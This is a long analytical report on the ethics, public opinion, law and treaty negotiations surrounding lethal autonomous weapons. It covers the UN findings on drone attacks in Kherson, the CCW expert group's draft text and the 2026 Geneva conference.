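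Riesen replies that the same objection applies to piloted drones and anything else that makes fighting safer, and that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons would be different. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* adds that governments that care about casualties have other reasons to avoid war, while those that don't would behave the same with or without robots. It also suggests that aggression and oppression matter more than the number of wars, and that autonomous weapons might help other countries respond to both.

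None of them includes data, and the war in Ukraine supports parts of each argument. Russia has continued fighting despite enormous losses, so casualties don't restrain every government. Drones have also helped Ukraine keep defending itself. This may prolong the war, but it could make other countries less willing to invade a neighbour that has many drones.

Researchers could compare how often governments used force before and after they acquired armed drones. But governments that expect to fight buy more weapons, so a rise in the use of force wouldn't prove that the drones caused it.

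### Killing without being in danger

In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that war without risk undermines the usual justification for killing enemy soldiers, many of whom are conscripts who have done nothing wrong personally. He bases the right to kill them on mutual danger, since each soldier threatens the other and both act in a kind of self-defence. If one side is perfectly safe, its enemies no longer threaten it, and this justification disappears. The paradox is that a state has good reason to protect its soldiers but may lose the right to kill as soldiers do if it protects them completely.

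Kahn concludes that riskless warfare must become policing, with different rules on using force and different institutions to control it. This would be a large change, because police officers can't shoot people just for belonging to a hostile organisation and usually have to arrest them if they can.

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* rejects the idea that armies owe their enemies a fair fight, because someone who is justly defending himself doesn't have to give his attacker a chance of winning. That is true, but Kahn's argument is about whom a soldier may kill. An unequal fight matters to him because it removes the danger that makes the enemy a legitimate target.

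A better reply is that enemy soldiers may still threaten other people, such as villagers they are shelling, even if the drone pilot is safe in Nevada. Kahn's argument is stronger when the enemy can't currently harm anyone, as when a drone hunts fleeing soldiers, though they may fight again the next day.

Few wars are free of risk for either side. Kahn was writing about American military policy, and his argument fits Ukraine, where both armies use drones and hunt each other's pilots, less well than it fits a powerful state attacking people who can't shoot back.

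Despite this disagreement, Kahn and Arkin both think that an army whose machines do the fighting has less excuse for killing people it could capture or leave alone. Arkin expects engineers to build that restraint into the machines, while Kahn thinks the law should require it.

### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

Russian drone pilots in southern Ukraine were in no danger from the civilians they watched, but many attacked them anyway. In May 2025 the UN-appointed Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of attacking civilians. UN Geneva (2025) reports that the drone attacks began in July 2024 and covered Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro river. The attacks had killed roughly 150 civilians, according to JURIST's *UN investigators*.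 Some pilots deliberately targeted ambulances, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Drone Attacks In Ukraine's Kherson Amount To War Crimes, Says UN*.

The Kyiv Independent reports that the evidence came from more than 300 videos, more than 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews with victims, witnesses and local officials. The commission found that the attacks repeatedly followed the same pattern, and took this as proof that someone had planned and directed them. Its press release, published by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center as *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces’ drone attacks against civilians* (2025), describes a coordinated state policy.

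By October the commission had traced the attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the river, in three provinces. It concluded that they were meant to drive people from their homes and amounted to the crime of forcible transfer, according to UN News (2025).

The Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes* refers to Russian "operators" who routinely targeted civilians, and the UN commission found that they did so on purpose. Because people chose the targets, these attacks can't show how well software distinguishes civilians from soldiers.

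The findings count against the assumption that human control alone protects civilians. It protects them only if the person in control, or somebody above him, wants them to live. The findings also weaken Arkin's case, because a pilot who attacks an ambulance from across a river isn't acting out of fear for his life. Removing fear may prevent some panicked shootings, but it doesn't stop attacks that are part of a policy of terror.

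Autonomy could make such a campaign easier or harder. Software that blocked attacks on ambulances would hinder it, but a government that wanted to attack them would presumably remove that restriction. A human pilot can refuse, as Leveringhaus points out, and can later testify about his orders. A government with autonomous drones would need fewer people willing to kill civilians, and fewer people would know what it had done.

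### The effect on operators

People who kill from a safe distance can still suffer moral injury, which is damage to a person's conscience after he does, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates his moral beliefs. It typically involves guilt, shame and a loss of trust, while post-traumatic stress has more to do with fear and danger. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander 2025) cites a study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber that found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between pilots of remotely piloted and crewed aircraft, but a review it also cites found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. These crews may watch their targets closely on a screen, and a former commander at their base in Nevada described the distance to the target as 18 inches rather than 8,000 miles.

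Riesen expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm because fewer people would have to make decisions about killing, and because commanders, engineers and regulators would share responsibility for mistakes. He compares guilt to pain and argues that a hundred people feeling one unit each is better than one person feeling a hundred.

Heyns warned against spreading responsibility in this way. Riesen answers that doing so can't make a machine behave worse. But it might affect the people who test the machine and decide where to use it, if each expects to bear only a hundredth of the blame.

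Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that operators would feel so detached. Some soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their bomb-disposal robots and held funeral-like rituals for them, and a few risked their lives to protect them. He also compares the operator of an autonomous weapon to a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver may feel terrible regret, and so might an operator whose weapon killed a family. Alexander cites Galliott's suggestion that losing control over a lethal decision could itself cause moral injury.

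This is only a theory so far, and Alexander acknowledges that the only data come from crews who fly drones by remote control. Grief for a broken robot is also different from guilt over the people a robot kills. The theory may be most relevant to operators who approve targets that software has selected. An operator with five seconds to consider each target could feel fully responsible for a death without having had a real chance to prevent it.

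### Who has to prove what

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* divides the burden of proof between the two sides. It argues that anyone who wants to use a particular autonomous weapon should have to show, in realistic tests, that the weapon can comply with the laws of war. The article opposes a general ban but predicts that many designs based on machine learning will fail such tests.

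The claim that every possible autonomous weapon must break the law is much harder to defend, because one counterexample refutes it. The article suggests an uncrewed fighter that attacks only enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilians. For other objections, such as the fear that wars will become more frequent, it puts the burden of proof on supporters of a ban. They are asking threatened countries such as Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea to give up a weapon that might protect their citizens, so they need a reason as widely accepted as national defence.

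The demand for realistic tests is reasonable. The fighter example counts against the sweeping claim, but it doesn't help justify a drone that searches a wood for people. The burden on supporters of a ban also depends on how useful these weapons are. The article assumes they would bring a large military advantage, but weapons that choose their own targets have so far accounted for few hits in Ukraine, if any. If both sides had them, part of the advantage would cancel out. A general ban would also require Russia to give up the same weapons as Ukraine, although Ukraine would have reason to doubt that Russia would comply.

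Better evidence on four disputed facts could change the argument.

| Disputed fact | Evidence that would favour autonomous weapons | Evidence that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about civilians | Software attacks fewer civilians than human pilots do in the same conditions | It attacks more, or its mistakes are too unpredictable to prevent |
| Surrender and wounds | Drones reliably break off attacks, even at night or in smoke | They often miss the signs, or armies switch the feature off |
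| Decisions to go to war | Governments with these weapons use force no more often than similar governments without them | They use force more often when facing similar threats |
| Harm to operators | Operators suffer less moral injury than drone pilots | They suffer as much or more |

Riesen's case depends heavily on the first two rows, because he defends only weapons that obey the laws of war as well as piloted ones do. Better results would not necessarily persuade Strawser, who objected to autonomous weapons on principle. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that better technology could make the argument about civilians obsolete.

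The claim in the first row would be the easiest to test. An army could fly unarmed drones over volunteers dressed as soldiers, farmers and medics, then compare the software's choices with those of human pilots who saw the same pictures.

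## What surveys find about moral attitudes

In early 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, designed the questions so that the uses differed in whether they involved killing and how much they left to the machine. Support was lowest for a system that kills without human involvement, but the average answer still leaned in its favour in eight of the nine countries.

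Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each country, with quotas for age, gender and region. Six of the countries were European (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Finland), and the others were the United States, China and Taiwan. Answers ran from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so 4 is neutral, although the study gives the midpoint as 3.5. The averages below are simple means of the nine national scores.

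| What the AI does | Involves killing | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | 5.27 | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | No | 5.15 | 4.94 (UK) | 5.47 (China) |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 5.10 | 4.71 (UK) | 5.52 (China) |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 5.05 | 4.67 (UK) | 5.41 (China) |
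| Suggests attacks during combat | Yes | 4.92 | 4.45 (UK) | 5.40 (China) |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 4.51 | 3.89 (UK) | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

The last step, from suggesting attacks to carrying them out alone, lowered scores by about 0.4 points, roughly three times as much as any other step down the table. The other comparisons isolate the effect of autonomy less well, because an evacuation route and a jamming drone, for example, also differ in purpose.

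Respondents' views varied widely around these averages. Americans gave the fully autonomous system an average of 4.31, but their answers were spread about as widely as if equal numbers had chosen each point on the scale. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support, far less than differences within them. Jungherr and colleagues warn against reading too much into national averages, since people in different countries may use the scale differently. Respondents in China may also have been cautious about criticising military technology in an online survey.

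### Liking AI and liking military AI

The best predictor of support was how beneficial people thought AI was for society. For each point higher they rated it on a seven-point scale, support for the six uses was 0.45 points higher, with the other measured attitudes held constant. Willingness to use military force came second, at 0.17 points. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference. Together with age, gender, education and views of world politics, these attitudes explained about 39 per cent of the variation in support.

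The weak result for principled opposition is understandable, because three of the six uses don't involve killing, and someone who rejects killer robots has no particular reason to reject the analysis of satellite images. For the fully autonomous system alone, Jungherr and colleagues found that each point of principled opposition lowered support by 0.13, while each point of perceived benefit still raised it by 0.53.

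People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents think a dangerous technology is too powerful to leave to rivals. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings on most questions. That habit would link support with perceived benefits, perceived risks and confidence in international rules, and the study found all three links. It would also exaggerate the link with perceived benefits, but probably not fully explain it, since that link was more than four times as strong as the one with risks.

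A survey taken at one moment can't show that liking AI causes people to accept military AI. Changes over time would be better evidence. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026. If general attitudes to AI drive attitudes to military AI, American support for military AI should have fallen too.

### Effects of wording

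The same survey asked people how strongly they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement was 6.05 out of 7 in the United States and at least 5.49 in every country surveyed, yet in most countries people also leaned towards accepting a system that makes such decisions.

The question's wording probably explains part of this. It described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which may have made respondents think of missiles or tanks rather than a drone pursuing soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition.

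About 12 per cent of respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". That answer made up 28.5 per cent of the replies in France but under 7 per cent in China. People with strong principled objections were more likely than others to give no ratings, so the averages in the table probably overstate support a little.

The results of American polls depend heavily on the options offered. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the technology policy think-tank ITIF, reports a February poll of 1,976 adults in which 49 per cent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21 per cent favoured deployment. A question that offered only support or opposition would have hidden the group that favoured research without deployment.

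In March the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), about 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be "left entirely" to AI. About 72 per cent supported requiring an operator to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon with careful orders arguably meets the first standard but not the second. Since the two questions drew almost the same support, most respondents probably weren't thinking about the difference between human command and human control.

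That poll also asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, and 29 per cent said yes while 57 per cent said no. But only 13 per cent opposed requiring human approval, so more than half of those who said yes must have supported that requirement or been unsure about it. Such inconsistent answers are weak evidence of what the public believes.

### Earlier polls and the dispute over context

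Campaigners have long used polls to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because the laws of war refer to the "dictates of public conscience". In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55 per cent of Americans opposed them. In 2018 Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reported that 61 per cent were opposed and 22 per cent in favour. Support was highest in India, at 50 per cent, while Israel was evenly split. In China 60 per cent were opposed.

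A second Ipsos poll, in 2020, asked opponents for their reasons. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 66 per cent said that such weapons would cross a moral line, 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might malfunction.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that answers would change if people knew what the weapon was for. In his 2015 experiment, 61 per cent of people supported the weapon when it protected American soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent did when it was used to attack and worked no better, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research. The experiment changed the weapon's purpose and effectiveness together, so the gap doesn't show which mattered more.

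Carpenter criticised Horowitz's survey wording in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that many people had not formed an opinion, and that their answers could mix feelings about autonomy with feelings about weapons in general. Both had a point, because answers to a bare question include those of pacifists who dislike every weapon, while a question stating that the weapons would better protect soldiers relies on a claim that critics dispute.

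### When rivals have the weapon

Americans are more willing to support developing autonomous weapons if other countries do so first. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 per cent of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. If other nations developed them first, 53 per cent supported it and 32 per cent opposed it. Strong support about doubled, to 25 per cent of the 3,128 adults surveyed, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). An earlier survey by Brookings, a Washington think-tank, found a similar rise in support, from 30 to 45 per cent.

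Other countries are developing such weapons, so the second question is closer to the real choice. But it is only about development, and a person could want the weapons built as a deterrent while opposing their use.

The University of Maryland's CISSM showed Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Majorities of 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, including the claim that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties. The arguments in favour convinced more people, and in the end 74 per cent supported a treaty with an international agency to enforce it.

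This is consistent with the Gallup result. Many Americans seem to want nobody to have these weapons, but don't want their country to be the only one without them. Opposition to the weapons will therefore be far higher in a poll on an enforced treaty than in one on how to deal with a rival.

### Mistakes, blame and dignity

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reports an experiment on 999 Americans that tested three of the main objections separately. Participants read about a commander fighting insurgents under a UN mandate, who could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Different versions changed each drone's risk of hitting the wrong target, or stated that military leaders would be responsible for civilian deaths. Participants then said which drone they preferred.

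When respondents had no information about the risk of error, they objected mostly to the autonomous drone. When its risk of error was even slightly lower than the piloted drone's, preferences shifted strongly towards it. Naming responsible commanders made no detectable difference. A follow-up survey found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

These results fit poorly with the reasons people gave Ipsos in 2020, when more opponents mentioned morality and accountability than malfunctions. People may not know why they object, or they may pick the most principled reason on the list. Participants may also have already assumed that a commander would be responsible, so that saying so told them nothing new. The experiment therefore can't rule out that accountability matters to them.

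The survey posed an easier choice than many real ones. Respondents had to compare two drones, so they could prefer the autonomous one while disliking both. They were also given the error rates as facts, whereas a real buyer would have to decide whether to believe the manufacturer.

*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested whether people object less to killing insurgents than other enemies. In the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about targeting errors had similar effects in all four countries, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive. China also scored high in the nine-country study, although Ipsos had found 60 per cent opposition there in 2018. Attitudes in China may have changed, but the surveys also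 asked different questions.

### Soldiers and future officers

Most of the military personnel in Carpenter's 2013 survey opposed autonomous weapons, as did most of the public. The survey is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two groups, and it does not support the idea that soldiers welcome weapons that civilians find repugnant. But it took place long before drones came to dominate the fighting in Ukraine, and service members were presumably a small part of a general sample.

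Later military studies mostly measure trust in AI, which is different from moral attitudes towards it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) summarises earlier work in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight. This caution resembles the public's preference for human supervision.

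Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were better at judging when to rely on the algorithm.

Their training may explain this, but the researchers say they can't prove it. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Only 45 per cent of the cadets invited took part. The result matters for the moral argument because human approval means little if the person approving just follows the software. The result doesn't show whether cadets think a machine should be allowed to choose whom to kill, or how well they would judge its advice under fire.

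### How firm the objection is, and whether it is sound

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's attitudes depends on their moral conviction and on whether they worry about the weapon's inherent features or its results. If the weapon makes fewer mistakes, people who fear mistakes should change their minds, but people who think no machine should ever decide to kill should not.

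The shift in *Algorithmic Aversion?* suggests that many Americans care mainly about errors, but others seem to object regardless of accuracy, since 46 per cent of ARI's respondents strongly rejected ever letting AI weapons decide alone. Opposition to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons appears firmer. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* describes strong public aversion to them, and reports that people with strong moral objections to a type of weapon change their opinion only a little when it is more effective.

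Even firm objections may be based on false beliefs about autonomous weapons. Few respondents can have seen one, and many probably picture something from a film. The six uses in the nine-country study also leave out the most relevant case from Ukraine, a drone that steers itself to a soldier a pilot has just selected. People who know how such drones work might be more accepting of them, or more worried about what happens when the soldier tries to surrender.

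Surveys can't show whether Heyns's argument that a killing needs human deliberation is sound, because that doesn't depend on how many people agree with it. They are more relevant to Haiden's suggestion that sending a machine to kill someone might express disrespect, since that depends partly on how people see it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2015 poll in which 60 per cent said they would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one. Some may have felt that death by machine was an insult, but others may have thought that a human operator was more likely to spare them.

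## What governments have agreed and refused

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 states that belong to the CCW, the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, agreed to spend two years drafting rules for these weapons, but put off deciding whether the rules will be binding. Most Americans in the University of Maryland's survey supported going much further, with a treaty and an international agency to enforce it.

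### How the CCW works

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) sets its limits through protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary bombs or blinding lasers. A state has to obey only the protocols it has accepted. Supporters of binding rules want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

The member states decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any state objects. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference in a dispute over observers' rights.

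Campaigners see this as rule by a minority. Varella (2024) made that complaint in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, halfway through the latest round of talks. The usual defence is that rules on these weapons matter little unless the countries that build them take part. South Korea and Japan made this point at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

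States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the CCW produces, but Russia could stay out of it, and Ukraine would then have little reason to join.

### What the experts' text would ban and regulate

In 2023 the member states asked a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. They met formally for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

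The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows the basic approach, although the experts changed parts of it before September. It would prohibit using autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also prohibit directing autonomous weapons at civilians. States could not make, buy or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

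Almost everything the draft prohibits is already illegal with any weapon. The clause on making and buying probably adds the most to existing law. The draft does not ban a weapon just because it selects which people to kill.

The draft regulates the remaining autonomous weapons, mostly by listing what states "should" do. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should ensure that people can switch the weapon off in time, or that it can disable itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly on its own, for example by learning during the operation. States should also test the weapons, train the people who use them, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

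One measure would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objects". The drafters probably didn't intend to rule out attacks on soldiers, since the clause's stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians. But read literally, the wording would rule them out, because soldiers are not objects.

### How the text treats human control

The December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but does not define it. The measures above are examples of how to achieve it. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the experts to attach the word "human" to both nouns, presumably to prevent anyone from arguing that a computer may exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

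After the experts adopted their report, Italy said that people exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Turkey had stated before the adoption that it saw no requirement for constant, direct human control at every stage, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing session. An officer might therefore comply if he sets the area, time limit and kinds of target, then launches a drone that he can no longer see. This is closer to the "meaningful human command" that Filler defends than to control over each attack.

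Several delegations were disappointed with the final version. Austria complained that a few states had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France listed missing subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, and technical requirements for testing. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human judgment and control. The United States was much happier with the result, but agreed that the group had not settled when states should review a modified weapon. That gap matters for drones because a software update can change how they choose targets without altering any of their parts.

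### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The December draft covers weapons that can identify, choose and attack a target with no human operator taking part in those steps. In den Bosch explained in the closing session that the group had agreed to define these weapons by what they can do, and had declined to define them by their purpose or main function. A drone like Anduril's Altius, which can run a whole mission unaided, would apparently count as autonomous even if its owner required a person to approve every attack.

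The definition leaves out weapons that pursue a "specific group of targets" chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that those people had identified. If they choose only a category and the weapon finds the members, the weapon counts as autonomous. "The twelve people in that farmhouse" would be a specific group, and "any soldier in this wood" would be a category, but his explanation doesn't fully settle how the definition applies if the twelve run into the wood.

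The Red Cross supports this definition but wants stricter rules. Its August working paper (ICRC, 2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, not a house that becomes a target because soldiers are using it. The proposal would treat the two sides in the radar-station example very differently.

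| What the drone can do | Experts' definition | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Steer itself to a soldier the pilot has marked, and nothing more | Not autonomous | Not affected |
| Search a wood for any soldier | Autonomous, but not banned for that reason | Banned |
| Search for the radar station | Autonomous, but not banned for that reason | Allowed within limits, since a military radar is military by nature |

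The attackers could send an autonomous drone against the radar, but the defenders could not use one to hunt the twelve-person team.

### The November conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states backed a joint statement. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them members of the CCW. Halfway through the November conference, the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a count of 98. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a state can want a binding treaty without liking the experts' text. Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, which is weaker than the coalition's headline.

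Ninety-eight states could not outvote the others. After negotiating through the night into a Saturday morning, the conference's members gave the expert group a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But choosing a binding protocol in 2028 will still require consensus, so the states that refused one in November can refuse it again.

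**United States.** The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. At the September meeting, the U.S. delegate praised the new definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, and suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply that law.

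Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions or bans. Russia sees large advantages in these weapons and says they can make it easier to respect the laws of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes, which would leave other states unable to show that Russia had too little control.

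Ukraine was not among the seven states that Jurist names as leading the push for a protocol (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama). Its government treats autonomy mainly as a way to hold off a larger army. It has also let allies use its battlefield images to train targeting software. A binding rule would be riskier for Ukraine than for most of the states that support one, because Ukraine would suffer immediately if Russia cheated.

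The International Committee of the Red Cross said it "regrets" that the conference failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. It still wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Its reasons are humanitarian, and unlike the three governments, it has no army that would lose a weapon under such rules.

### American policy in force

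The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate" human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Its main safeguard is an internal review, in which senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval. The president's June memorandum allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended in September.

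The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. It aims for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). Creating the command wouldn't change how much human judgment the directive requires. But the command would start work with more than a year of the Geneva mandate left, and by then the United States may have more drones and units that a strict protocol would affect.

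### What the law already requires of a semi-autonomous attack

Governments agree that the existing laws of war apply to all these weapons. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but many of its rules bind every state as customary law.

Before a pilot marks an apparent soldier on his screen and lets the drone finish the attack, he and his commander must do everything feasible to check that the person is a lawful target. Under the protocol, they must treat him as a civilian if they remain in doubt. They must not attack if they expect civilian deaths that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. When choosing weapons or timing, they must take feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians.

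These duties continue after the drone locks on. If the soldier surrenders or turns out to be a medic, the pilot must call off the attack unless jamming has cut the link and made that impossible. But a commander who knows that the link usually fails in the last few hundred metres has to consider this before launch. An attack that is lawful over an empty field might be unlawful beside an aid station, where different people are likely to be in the drone's path within seconds.

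States that have joined the protocol must also review new weapons to check that they can be used lawfully. If an update allows a drone to pick a new target after losing the first, the old review no longer describes the weapon. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes a collection of scenarios from the UN's disarmament research institute about where autonomous weapons would make the law hard to follow.

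### Whether anyone could check a rule on targeting

A drone that attacks only what its pilot marks can have the same frame, camera, processor and warhead as one that searches for soldiers by itself. Inspectors might find the difference in the software, but the owner could install a different program the next day. Customs officers couldn't enforce a rule that treated the two drones differently, since both use the same parts.

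Under the December draft, states would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, without international inspections. They could choose whether to share information about the reviews. Turkey said in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Other governments would probably also object to sharing these, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises soldiers could learn to fool it.

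Even full access to a drone's software might not settle the matter. A drone has to recognise people and their gestures to spare those who surrender, but the same ability could help it hunt them, so finding it would prove little. Because the definition focuses on capability, inspectors would also have to establish everything the software could do, rather than what it did in one attack.

Wreckage can sometimes show whether a drone had a pilot during its flight. A drone with no radio receiver and no optical fibre can't have had one, so it must have flown to a fixed point or found its own target. But most small attack drones have a radio, so they could have been flown by a pilot or found their own targets.

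Records would be better evidence. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works, so the control station can store the picture, the time and his decision even if nobody sees the impact. A treaty could require armies to keep these records and produce them when investigators look into a death. Ukraine already collects video of its strikes on a huge scale, which suggests this is feasible. But the army under suspicion would hold the records, and could forge them or claim to have lost them. Encryption and sealed copies would make forgery harder, but a hostile government could still refuse to hand anything over.

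Outsiders could also compare the number of attacks with the number of operators. If twenty people hit 300 separate moving targets in one minute, each would have had four seconds per target. That would be good reason to suspect that software chose the targets, even if the records indicated otherwise. This test would not catch a state that cheated on a small scale.

Rules can work without inspections. Armies have largely complied with the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which provides for none. But they lose little by giving up lasers designed to blind people. A drone that can find its own targets is most valuable when jamming is heavy and operators are scarce, so the temptation to cheat would be greatest in a war like Ukraine's.

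A rule on autonomous targeting would still affect governments that intend to obey it. Their lawyers could refuse to approve a weapon, their companies could decline to build it, and their officers could face trial for using it. But nobody could verify an enemy's compliance in advance by examining its drones. Investigators could check an attack afterwards only if the army that carried it out cooperated or left unusually clear evidence.
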